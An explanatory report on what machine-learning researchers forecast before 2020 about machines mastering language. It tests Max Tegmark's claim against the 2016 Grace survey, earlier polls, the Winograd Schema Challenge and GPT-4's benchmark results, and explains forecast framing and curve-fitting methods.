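# What machine-learning researchers predicted before 2020 about machines mastering language and knowledge

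## The claim that experts were decades out, and how to test it

Between 2016 and 2019, several research groups asked machine-learning researchers when computers would be able to translate, answer questions, write essays and programs, and eventually match people at all work. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next), which could do many of the language tasks on that list. According to a common account, most experts had thought such a machine was decades away.

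Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, has made this claim in public at least four times. In a 2025 interview on Curt Jaimungal's podcast Theories of Everything, titled *Physics Absorbed Artificial Intelligence & (Maybe) Consciousness*, he recalled that six or seven years earlier most of his colleagues had thought human-level mastery of language and knowledge was decades away. That would have been in about 2018 or 2019.

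The details of Tegmark's claim vary between tellings. In a September 2023 interview, published as *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he said that only three years earlier "most experts" had thought an artificial general intelligence able to master language and common knowledge well enough to fool a human being was decades off. On a podcast recorded in 2024, Sana's *Max Tegmark*, he went back four years and spoke of "most of my colleagues" and of something as smart as ChatGPT-4, an informal name for GPT-4. At a conference in Lisbon that November, as paraphrased in Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he went back six years and spoke of most AI experts. The starting date is therefore about 2020 in two of the tellings and about 2018 in the other two. The difference matters because GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-4, came out in 2020, so a researcher who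 still said "decades" at the end of that year had seen evidence that nobody had in 2018.

Tegmark also said on the Sana podcast that his colleagues made this prediction because they believed nobody could build a machine that mastered language and knowledge until science had worked out how the brain does it, which they thought was still far off. He compared them to someone in 1900 who thinks flying machines can't be built until engineers have understood mechanical birds.

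Tegmark uses the story as a premise in an argument about the present. According to Video Highlight's summary of the Jaimungal interview, *Max Tegmark Says Physics Just Swallowed AI*, he went on to say that many people now expect broadly human-level machines within a few years. Elsewhere he likens GPT-4 to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi built in Chicago in 1942. The reactor was harmless in itself, but physicists took it as a sign that the bomb was only a few years off. The argument is that if experts misjudged language by decades, nobody should take comfort when experts say the next step is decades away. Its strength depends in part on whether the experts really did misjudge language by that much.

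Tegmark recalls what colleagues thought but cites no count of them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio similarly writes that human levels of *broad* cognitive competence, a bigger goal, once seemed decades or even centuries away. Such memories are hard to check because machine-learning researchers rarely register predictions, as the blog Planned Obsolescence notes. For that reason, it treats the surveys run by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts as the best systematic evidence. It also judges the 2016 forecasts reasonably well calibrated on the whole, though too slow on language, which sounds like a smaller error than "decades".

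### What GPT-4 could do in March 2023

The best-known figure for GPT-4 is its score on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions on a wide range of academic and professional subjects. The questions come from sources such as practice papers for the GRE, the American entrance test for graduate school, and for the Advanced Placement exams that American high-school pupils sit for university credit. Each question has four answers, so blind guessing earns about 25%. When the test appeared in September 2020, most models scored barely above that, though GPT-3 reached 44%. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%.

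Planned Obsolescence compares these results with an expert level of 89.8%, which represents people at the 95th percentile of those who take each test. GPT-3 had covered about 29% of the distance from guessing to expert level, and GPT-4 about 95%. This level combines the performance of many specialists, and the average person would probably struggle with the questions. However, choosing among four answers is a narrow use of language, so a high score is good evidence of knowledge and reading ability but rather weak evidence that a system can write a decent page.

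The Uniform Bar Exam, which prospective American lawyers have to pass, also includes written answers. Henshall (2024) reports in *When Might AI Outsmart Us?* that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, in the top 10% of human candidates. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT and only months older, scored 213, in the bottom 10%. Percentiles depend on which candidates are included in the comparison, so the 85-point gap between the two models is more reliable than their percentiles.

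OpenAI also described GPT-4's failures in the technical report that came with it. The model "hallucinated", stating falsehoods as fact. It made simple reasoning mistakes that seemed inconsistent with its exam results, and it could accept obviously false statements from a user. It could take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and it did not learn from experience. Bengio, who credits GPT-4 with mastering language, allows for some of these failures when he calls its conversation highly proficient but sometimes unreliable.

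In this report, "GPT-4 level" means this ability with language and knowledge, including its failures, as it stood in March 2023. The systems of 2026 are far more capable. Whether GPT-4 level counts as mastery is partly a matter of taste, and the answer affects how we judge the experts' predictions. If the hallucinations rule out mastery, then a researcher who expected in 2018 that machines would not master language by 2023 was right.

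### The questions that stand in for the missing one

No known survey from 2016 to 2019 included the question needed to test Tegmark's claim directly, which is when a single general-purpose program would handle language and general knowledge about as well as an educated person. Researchers did answer related questions, so anyone testing the claim has to use those answers.

Forecasts about specific language tasks come closest to testing the claim. In 2016 Grace and her colleagues asked a group of 352 machine-learning researchers about 32 tasks, or milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* highlights folding laundry, writing high-school essays and beating people at the video game Angry Birds. Thirteen of the 32 involve natural language, speech or code. Because each task has a definite wording, one can check GPT-4 against them one at a time.

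The milestones are still easier than the all-round system Tegmark has in mind. If one system can do everything on a list, then machines can do each thing on it. A consistent forecaster therefore cannot think the all-round system more likely by 2023 than the least likely task on the list, and will normally think it less likely. So if the same people had been asked about the all-round system, they should have named dates at least as late as their milestone dates. Late dates for essays and translation would be strong evidence that researchers did not foresee GPT-4, but early dates would not show that they did.

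In the 2016 survey, a task counted as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to, even if nobody had built it. A milestone was therefore met no later than the release of a system that does the task, and may have been met a year or more earlier.

Forecasts measured in decades are easiest to find for **high-level machine intelligence** (HLMI). The 2016 survey defined it as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, though other surveys used less demanding definitions. "Every task" includes plumbing and surgery, neither of which GPT-4 could do, so a researcher in 2018 could consistently have predicted a GPT-4 level system in 2023 and HLMI in 2060. A later survey found a similar gap. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in autumn 2023, half a year after GPT-4 came out, and Henshall reports that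 their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, still more than two decades away.

We can infer what a forecaster expected of language from an HLMI forecast only if the forecaster thought the two were inseparable. Tegmark remembers his colleagues thinking something close to this, because they believed both had to wait for an understanding of the brain. Surveys that cover both HLMI and language tasks let us check whether a group held this view. If a group puts most language tasks much earlier than HLMI, then the group as a whole did not believe that competent language had to wait for general intelligence, even if some members did.

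**The automation of whole occupations** is the most distant stand-in. To replace a worker, a machine must do every task in the job at a tolerable price. The bar exam, for example, covers part of what a lawyer must know, but the job also includes meeting clients, appearing in court and answering for mistakes. A machine passing the exam in 2023 therefore doesn't disprove a forecast that machines will replace lawyers in 2050. Forecasts about jobs show how wide a gap the respondents saw between doing a task and doing the whole job, but they are very weak evidence of when the respondents expected fluent machines.

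### How to read a forecast that is spread over time

Respondents in these surveys spread their probability for an event over many years rather than naming a single year. Most of the confusion about whether they were "wrong" comes from reducing that spread to one date.

In an invented example, survey organisers in 2016 ask a researcher, Anna, in how many years there will be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that a machine has written a passable school essay. She answers 4, 10 and 30 years, which means 2020, 2026 and 2046. Straight lines between her answers give the chances for the years in between.

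| By the end of | Chance that it has happened | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10% | Anna's answer |
| 2023 | 30% | halfway between 2020 and 2026 |
| 2026 | 50% | Anna's answer |
| 2036 | 70% | halfway between 2026 and 2046 |
| 2046 | 90% | Anna's answer |

Survey analysts apply the same principle, but they fit a smooth curve instead of the straight lines used in this table, and they combine all respondents' curves into one, called the aggregate forecast.

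Anna has answered in the *fixed-probabilities framing*, in which the organisers set the chances and she gives a year for each. In the *fixed-years framing*, they would ask her for the chances at set dates, say 10, 20 and 50 years from now. If she is consistent, she will say 50% for 2026, 70% for 2036 and something above 90% for 2066. Real people need not be consistent, and a change of framing can move their dates by years, so a quoted date is incomplete without its framing.

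If the essay machine arrives in 2023, Anna's 50% date was three years too late, but she had given a 30% chance to an arrival by then, so it would be unfair to call her astonished. Suppose instead that her 10% date stayed at 2020 but her 50% date was 2044. A newspaper would report that Anna thinks essay-writing machines are decades away, and by the usual convention it would be correct, yet she would still have given a 15% chance to an arrival by 2023. Another researcher might put the 10% date at 2050 and give almost no chance to an arrival by 2023. "Decades away" describes both of these forecasts equally well, though only the second nearly ruled out an arrival by 2023. Testing Tegmark's claim therefore requires knowing how much probability the researchers placed on the years up to 2023, which can't be determined from the 50% date alone.

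His claim is also about *most* experts, and an aggregate curve does not show how many experts held a given view. Henshall notes that in the 2023 survey, 10% of the experts thought human-level AI as likely as not by 2030, while 18% thought it would not come until after 2100. With views this far apart, a single combined date may match the opinion of very few experts.

A single event can be strong evidence against a forecast that called it nearly impossible, but it is weak evidence against other forecasts. Testing those requires many cases. If a group's forecasts are well calibrated, about one event in ten should arrive before its 10% date and about half before their 50% dates. If half arrived before their 10% dates, the group's dates were too late, even if each early arrival had a good explanation.

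The usual way to put a number on such a record is the Brier score. One takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, squares it, and averages the squares over all the forecasts. Lower is better. For Anna's 30%:

- the event happens by 2023: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49
- the event does not happen by 2023: (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09

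Someone who gives every event a 50% chance always scores 0.25, which is better than Anna's 0.49 on the essay machine. But if events to which she gives a 30% chance happen about three times in ten, her average over many such forecasts is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, which is better than 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. A researcher who had given the essay machine a 2% chance would score 0.96.

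Scores like these become informative when there are many of them. The social scientist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 experts between 1984 and 2003, on questions such as whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev, and by Henshall's account the experts often did no better than chance. Nobody has a record of that size for machine-learning researchers. The thirteen language tasks of 2016 are also not fully independent trials, because one better language model can accomplish several of them in the same month. A poor score on all of them may result from a single misjudgement about language models.

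## What researchers expected of language machines up to 2016

When Grace and her colleagues sent out their questionnaire in May 2016, machine learning had just had several very good years with images and sound, but a less convincing start with language. Google had reported that a neural network cut the errors in its voicemail transcripts by 49%. About five months before the questionnaire, Christopher Manning, a Stanford computer scientist and linguist, compared progress in these areas in *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* (Manning, 2015). He found only modest gains on higher-level language problems, where a program has to deal with what a text means. He thought the gains could easily stay modest, since dramatic improvements might only be possible in processing signals such as sound and pictures.

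### Language systems in 2015 and early 2016

Neural networks calculate with numbers, but words are arbitrary symbols. The spelling of "boat", for example, has no connection to water. Researchers dealt with this by giving each word a vector, a list of numbers that a program adjusts as it processes a large amount of text, so that related words end up with similar lists. The vectors capture some meaning. In an example from MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015), the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is the same as the difference between those for "husband" and "wife". Manning credited most of the progress in language up to then to these vectors, and rather little to deep networks themselves.

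Researchers used recurrent networks to handle whole sentences. These networks take in one word at a time and after each word update a running summary, which is a list of numbers. To translate English into French, one network reads the whole English sentence, and a second starts from the finished summary and produces the French sentence word by word, taking account of the words it has already produced. The networks learn from many pairs of sentences that people have translated, without hand-written grammar rules. The same design can turn any sequence of words into another, such as an email into a reply. In *AI's Language Problem* (MIT Technology Review, August 2016), the journalist Will Knight described the accuracy of such translation as excellent, but his main point was that nobody knew how to build a machine that truly understood language.

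Work on answering questions about a given passage was at an earlier stage. Yann LeCun's laboratory at Facebook had built "memory networks", which attach a store of facts to a neural network so that new input doesn't overwrite what it has already read. The researchers trained one on short stories in which people move between rooms ("Fred moved to the bedroom and Joe went to the kitchen"). Given a very simplified plot of *The Lord of the Rings*, it could then answer "Where is the ring?" and "Where was Frodo before Mount Doom?", even though many of the names were new to it. In 2015 LeCun's goal was a program that would understand from "Yann picked up the bottle and walked out of the room" that the bottle had left too, which is far short of what a school essay requires.

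Quoc Le, one of the Google researchers behind the paired networks, built a conversation program that shows how such systems failed. He trained it on the dialogue of 18,900 films. Knight reports that when Le asked about the purpose of life, the program replied "To serve the greater good", and that it answered "Four, I think" when he asked how many legs a cat has and "Eight" when he asked the same about a centipede.

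The program's answer, "eight", is wrong, since adult centipedes have at least thirty legs, but it is a believable number for a small crawling animal. The program had learned which replies tend to follow which lines in films, and for that purpose "eight" is about as good as the true number. Its correct answer about the cat presumably came about in the same way. Users could not tell from a reply's fluency whether there was any knowledge behind it, so it was hard to judge progress by talking to the machine.

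### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, had proposed a test meant to avoid this difficulty. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis on language contained the first example. Its best-known item is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The machine must identify what is too large, the trophy or the suitcase.

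People answer at once, without noticing that they are reasoning. An object fits into a container only if it is smaller than the space inside, so if it doesn't fit, either the object is too large or the container is too small. In the sentence, something is too large, so "it" must be the trophy. If we change "large" to "small", "it" must be the suitcase, by the same reasoning. A translator into French also has to work out what "it" refers to, because the French pronoun must agree in gender with either *trophée*, which is masculine, or *valise*, which is feminine.

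Every item in the test is a pair of this sort, with two nearly identical sentences and opposite answers. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun will get one half of each pair right and the other half wrong. Since the examiners choose a half at random, the program can expect to score 50%, no better than guessing. Levesque also excluded pairs that word associations would give away. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" is unsuitable because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Without these shortcuts, general knowledge about sizes, containers, weights and people's motives seemed to be the only way left to find the answer. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop the test, recall in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that this assumption seemed reasonable in 1972 and still did in 2011.

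Some colleagues disagreed from the start. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, warned in a February 2011 email that clever engineers would solve the pronoun puzzle by brute force without making any progress on understanding. Ed Hovy, a computational linguist, said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it.

The only contest took place in July 2016, just after the 2016 survey closed, at IJCAI, one of the main AI conferences. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz set out the rules in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*. To win $25,000, a program had to score at least 90% in each of two rounds and come within five points of human performance. The first round used 60 ambiguous pronouns, most of them from published books, because true Winograd pairs are laborious to write. One came from a children's story: "The donkey wished a wart on its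 hind leg would disappear, and it did."

Four teams entered six programs in the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge. After the organisers corrected for a punctuation problem in the input files, Denis Robert's program scored 31.7%, Patrick Dhondt's 45% and Nicos Isaak's 48.3%, while Quan Liu's three programs scored 48.3%, 58.3% and 58.3%. Blind guessing would have earned a little under half, since some questions had three candidate answers. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016), in *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, tested the material on 21 people and found 91% agreement with the intended answers, then picked the clearest items for the contest. No program qualified for the second round, so the organisers never held it. Liu's programs used neural networks. Most of the others relied on hand-coded knowledge, and Kocijan and colleagues say the makers of these programs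 had supplied only the facts needed for the examples already published.

So anyone who said in mid-2016 that common sense was out of reach for machines had good evidence, but by mid-2019 that evidence no longer held. The dates below come from Kocijan and colleagues, and the first score comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023).

| When | Result on Winograd's kind of sentence |
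|---|---|
| 2018 | 57.1%, the first score better than chance on the original collection |
| May 2019 | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | 90.1% |

The two results of 2019 came from language models based on the transformer, a newer network design. Their developers trained them first on very large amounts of ordinary text and then on extra sentences resembling the test. Vid Kocijan, who helped produce the 72.5% result, was a graduate student at the time, as Hovy had predicted. Nobody collected the prize, because the sponsor had withdrawn it.

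Kocijan and colleagues don't accept that the machines had acquired common sense. They cite a finding that simple word associations solve 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set, and a study by Elazar and colleagues in which language models scored significantly lower under stricter conditions. They conclude that Hofstadter and the other doubters were right about the test. Two of the five authors, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, are long-standing critics of deep learning, but the objection about associations is easy to check and looks sound. In 2016, a score near chance gave forecasters very little indication of how soon a high score would come, and when it came, the people who had designed the test no longer thought it settled whether machines had common sense.

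### Two polls about something larger

Before the 2016 survey, journalists and researchers writing about expert opinion usually relied on a poll by two Oxford philosophers. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*) asked four groups about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". The 2016 survey used a stricter definition. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine existing. The table gives the median answers.

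| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

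The headline date of 2040 depends heavily on who replied. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI researchers. He adds that the largest group came from conferences devoted to building general intelligence, whose participants would probably think it was near. The most cited authors put their 50% date ten years later.

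Like other forecasts of HLMI, these dates don't show when the respondents expected machines to master language, since most professions also require other abilities. They do imply a minimum probability for convincing conversation, because Müller and Bostrom remark that such a machine could very likely pass a classic Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, so to be consistent, that respondent had to give convincing conversation by then a chance of about 10% or more.

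An even earlier poll did ask about conversation. In 2009 Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel questioned 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence, who gave 2040 as their 50% date for a machine passing the Turing test. These respondents were inclined to optimism, yet they still thought the achievement was decades away. However, Müller and Bostrom note that the poll treated the Turing test as covering all of human intelligence, and its date for Nobel-level research was only five years later. The respondents were therefore probably not picturing a fluent program that makes simple reasoning mistakes.

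Müller and Bostrom also asked which lines of research might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, and let respondents choose more than one. Cognitive science came first with 48%. Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience got 42%, artificial neural networks 40% and large datasets 36%. The answers bear on Tegmark's recollection that his colleagues thought machines would have to wait for an understanding of the brain. The study of minds and brains was popular, but there was no approach that a majority chose, and many respondents saw promise in neural networks and large datasets, which were later used to build GPT-4.

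Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, doubted that such polls represented the field. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for a long record of contributions, a single question on his behalf, and 80 replied. The question, as given in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

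These numbers strongly support "decades away", but only for superintelligence. A program that wrote and reasoned as well as an educated adult would fall far short of the definition, which also requires outdoing the best scientists at science. The answers are also coarse, since "more than 25 years" covers both 2042 and 2500. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who chose that answer, later wrote a reply to Etzioni with Allan Dafoe titled *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

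### What named researchers said at the time

Among the individual researchers who talked about language directly, the boldest was Geoffrey Hinton, who divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto. Answering questions on Reddit in November 2014, he said he expected the most exciting areas of the next five years to be "really understanding text and videos". Manning and KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014) both recorded the remark at the time. He said he would be disappointed if by then no program could watch a YouTube video and tell the story of what happened. In May 2015 he predicted that computers would have "common sense" within a decade, according to the Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015). That meant by 2025, two years after the release of GPT-4. Hinton worked for a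 company that stood to benefit from confident predictions, but he was also one of the most respected people in the field.

LeCun was hopeful but more guarded. In August 2015 he told MIT Technology Review that "the revolution is on the way", though he admitted that neural networks had shown only very simple reasoning and that nobody had worked out how to teach them to plan. VentureBeat's *Facebook wants chatbots to learn the way people do* (2016) reported that he told a conference that year that deep learning was not yet advanced enough for computers to understand language.

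Others doubted the method itself. Michael Jordan, a leading machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, said in September 2014 that he was much less convinced by deep learning's results in language than in vision, and also less convinced that feeding huge amounts of data to a black box was the way forward. Manning agreed with him about the results but not about the method. In 2015 Gary Marcus, then a psychologist at New York University, suggested that language might be a domain where people never have enough data, and Etzioni argued that conversation needs logic and planning, which are very unlike what neural networks did best. In 2016 Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, told Knight that real AI was "not just going to be data-rich deep learning". Josh Tenenbaum of MIT thought that language builds on abilities infants have before they can talk, such as seeing, moving and guessing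 what others want.

Tenenbaum's view resembles the one Tegmark remembers, but it concerns how children learn and doesn't require a full explanation of the brain first. None of these doubts came with a date. Jordan, Marcus and Li said that something was missing from the current approach, but they could have expected the missing part in five years or in fifty. Only a survey in which researchers gave years and probabilities could distinguish between these expectations.

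## The 2016 survey and its forecasts for language

In the 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers gave years and probabilities for thirteen language tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the aggregate forecast reached a 50% chance between 2023 and 2026 for eleven of them. The exceptions were writing a best-selling novel (2049) and translating a newly discovered language from a single parallel text (2033). These dates shift with how the organisers asked the question and combined the answers. For writing a school essay, the same survey can support 2023, 2026 or 2036.

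### Who answered

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not be more likely to respond. The questionnaire took about 12 minutes. According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, every tenth person who finished it received $250.

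To keep the questionnaire short, the organisers gave each respondent a random selection of the questions, including four of the 32 milestones. Each milestone therefore received only a few dozen responses. The video game StarCraft had the fewest, at 24, and the language tasks ranged from 27 for writing a novel to 47 for answering questions without definite answers. Half the respondents saw the fixed-probabilities framing and half the fixed-years framing, so a typical language task had about twenty responses per framing.

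The response rate was 21%, so the people who replied may have differed from those who did not. To check, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 406 respondents and a random sample of 399 authors who had not responded. The headline count of respondents is 352, so the 406 may include some who did not finish. The respondents had spent less time in the field, an average of 8.6 years against 11.1, and had fewer citations, an average of 2,741 against 4,528. About 5% of the respondents were women, compared with 10% of the non-respondents. The two groups had similar shares of people educated in Asia, Europe and North America.

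Grace and colleagues call these differences small, though the difference in citations seems larger than that. Their better argument is that neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected HLMI, so a sample with more senior people would probably have given much the same HLMI dates. There is no similar evidence for the language tasks, and it would be hard to get with so few answers per task.

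The respondents were experts in machine learning generally, and many must have worked on problems other than language. They were not practised forecasters either. When asked how much thought they had given to the arrival of HLMI or something similar, 33% chose "a little" or "very little", and 8% said it had been a particular interest.

### What the tasks required

The survey asked respondents when each task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year. A forecast of a 50% chance in seven years therefore meant a 50% chance that, by mid-2023, a company like Google could build the system within a year of deciding to. The definition did not require that anyone sell or use the system.

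In the essay task, the machine had to write a high-school history essay that would earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors. The example question was "How did the whaling industry affect the industrial revolution?" Plagiarism detectors at the time looked for copied passages, so a program could not succeed by submitting an essay it found online.

For ordinary translation, the machine had to do about as well as someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation. This applied to most types of text and most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. In another translation task, the machine had a single document in both English and a newly discovered language, like the Rosetta Stone, and had to translate a new text as well as a team of human experts. In the third, it had to learn to translate speech in a new language from only subtitled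 films in that language, although it could train on ordinary data for other languages.

There were three question-answering tasks:

- *Factoid questions* have short answers that are easy to find with Google, such as the name of the poison in oleander plants. The machine had to find the answer on the internet and do "better than an expert on the relevant topic", who could use the internet too.
- *Open-ended questions* had the same standard, but the answers need some explanation. One example was "What does it mean if my lights dim when I turn on the microwave?"
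- *Questions without definite answers* included whether the thylacine is extinct and how safe it is to see a chiropractor. Here the machine only had to give "good answers".

The standards for the remaining language tasks also range from modest to high. The Python task required short, readable code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list. The machine would get a definition of a sorted list and several examples of lists being sorted by quicksort. A transcription program had to match a typical person at transcribing varied accents in a noisy place, while a program reading aloud had to sound indistinguishable from a voice actor to an expert listener. For phone banking, the machine had to handle one-off requests as well as human operators do, "without annoying customers more than humans".

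Summaries of the survey leave out these details. The abstract of the journal version, by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues in *Viewpoint*, lists translating languages by 2024 and writing high-school essays by 2026 among the activities in which AI will "outperform humans". But the respondents were forecasting translation as good as an untrained bilingual's and essays that would get high grades, neither of which requires outperforming humans. Both are easier than the abstract suggests, and closer to what GPT-4 did in 2023.

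### The forecasts for the thirteen language tasks

The medians in the table come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a web page where Grace reported the results more fully, and the aggregate forecasts come from the paper. All periods are counted from 2016.

| Task | Fixed probabilities: median time to a 50% chance | Fixed years: median chance within 10 years | Aggregate forecast: time to a 50% chance |
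|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid questions | 5 years | 50% | 7.2 years (2023) |
| Transcription | 10 years | 65% | 7.8 years (2024) |
| Ordinary translation | 7 years | 50% | 8 years (2024) |
| Phone banking | 6 years | 40% | 8.2 years (2024) |
| Python code | 10 years | 50% | 8.2 years (2024) |
| Reading aloud | 10 years | 50% | 9 years (2025) |
| School essay | 7 years | 25% | 9.6 years (2026) |
| Open-ended questions | 10 years | 50% | 9.8 years (2026) |
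| Questions without definite answers | 10 years | 40% | 10 years (2026) |
| Translation learned from subtitles | 10 years | 30% | 10 years (2026) |
| Explaining game moves | 10 years | 30% | 10.2 years (2026) |
| Translation from a single parallel text | 20 years | 20% | 16.6 years (2033) |
| Best-selling novel | 30 years | 1% | 33 years (2049) |

In the fixed-probabilities column, eleven of the thirteen tasks have an even chance of being done by machines within ten years. Someone who read only that column in 2016 would have concluded that machines would probably be able to do most of these tasks, considered individually, by 2026.

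The forecasts in the fixed-years column are less optimistic. If the respondents had treated the two framings as equivalent, a task with an even chance within seven years should have had more than a 50% chance within ten. But the median ten-year forecast was exactly 50% for ordinary translation and only 25% for the essay. Of the thirteen tasks, only transcription had a median above 50%.

The effect of the framing varied by task. To compare the median 50% dates, we can draw straight lines between the fixed-years answers, as in the table for Anna. The fixed-years framing then gives a later date for eight of the thirteen tasks, the same date for four (reading aloud, Python code, open-ended questions and translation from a single parallel text) and an earlier date for transcription. The gap is widest for the school essay, at thirteen years, so the essay is an extreme example of the framing's effect.

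Some of this unevenness is probably noise. Forty-two people answered the essay question, about 21 in each framing. With 21 answers, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from roughly the sixth-lowest answer to the sixth-highest, which can be a wide range when people disagree. Many respondents also seem to have favoured round numbers. Seven of the thirteen medians in the fixed-probabilities column are exactly ten years, although the tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

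Respondents expected a best-selling novel to take machines longer than the other language tasks. The median respondent in the fixed-years framing gave it a 1% chance by 2026, and the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities framing put even a 10% chance ten years away. The 2016 survey supports the claim that researchers thought language was "decades" away if that means creative writing at the level of the New York Times best-seller list, but gives much less support if it means school essays, translation or answers to factual questions.

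### The school essay in full

The two groups of respondents gave these median answers about the essay:

| Fixed-probabilities group | Fixed-years group |
|---|---|
| 10% chance in 2 years (2018) | 25% chance within 10 years (2026) |
| 50% chance in 7 years (2023) | 50% chance within 20 years (2036) |
| 90% chance in 15 years (2031) | 90% chance within 50 years (2066) |

Respondents were assigned to the two groups at random, yet their answers differ widely. One group's medians imply that a machine will almost certainly be able to write the essay by 2031, while the other's imply no better than a 50% chance by 2036.

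To combine such answers, Grace and colleagues first turned each respondent's three answers into a curve giving the chance that the task would be feasible by each year. They used the **gamma distribution**, a family of curves often used for waiting times. A gamma curve starts at zero, rises, and levels off towards 100%. Two numbers determine the curve. The *shape* controls whether the chance starts to rise at once or after a delay, and the *scale* stretches the curve over a longer or shorter time.

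Suppose one respondent gave 10%, 50% and 90% chances for 2, 7 and 15 years. (These years are really medians of separate answers, so there may have been no such person.) The computer tries a shape and a scale for the curve, calculates the chances it gives for those years, and adds up the squares of their differences from the respondent's percentages. It then adjusts the shape and scale to make that sum as small as possible, a method called least squares.

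For these answers the best curve has a shape of about 2 and a scale of about 4 years. With exactly those values, the chance that the task is feasible within *t* years is

1 − (1 + *t*/4) × e^(−*t*/4)

where e is about 2.718. After 7 years, *t*/4 is 1.75 and e^(−1.75) is 0.174, so the chance is 1 − 2.75 × 0.174, or 52%. One can picture this curve as the wait for two breakthroughs, one after the other, each of which takes four years on average but may come at any moment. A curve with shape 1 and scale 8 has the same average wait, eight years, but needs only one breakthrough, so it gives too much chance to the first two years.

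| Years from 2016 | Respondent's answer | Shape 2, scale 4 | Shape 1, scale 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 9% | 22% |
| 7 | 50% | 52% | 58% |
| 15 | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Sum of squared differences | | 0.0007 | 0.024 |

The gamma curve fits well here, but with only two adjustable numbers it cannot match every possible set of three answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the same method on data from the 2023 edition of the survey and found that a badly fitting gamma curve tends to match two answers closely and miss the third by a lot. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. A gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, as Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) point out in *Forecasting AI Progress*, so it cannot represent the view that something may never happen. However, the bad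 fits are a minority, and the combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match all three answers exactly.

For each future year, Grace and colleagues then averaged the probabilities from all the respondents' curves, giving the two framings equal weight. The aggregate forecast's 50% date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. It can differ from both the mean and the median of the respondents' own 50% dates.

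We can see the difference by averaging just two curves, one for each group's median answers about the essay. The gamma curve for the fixed-years answers has a shape of about 1.5 and a scale of about 16.5 years.

| Year | Curve for the fixed-probabilities medians | Curve for the fixed-years medians | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 52% | 16% | 34% |
| 2026 | 71% | 25% | 48% |
| 2029 | 84% | 34% | 59% |
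| 2036 | 96% | 51% | 74% |

The averaged curve reaches 50% after about ten and a half years, earlier than the midpoint of thirteen and a half years between the two groups' dates of 7 and 20 years. This is because the fixed-probabilities curve rises steeply and is already most of the way to 100% by 2026. The published aggregate, which uses all the individual curves, is 9.6 years, not far from this rough estimate.

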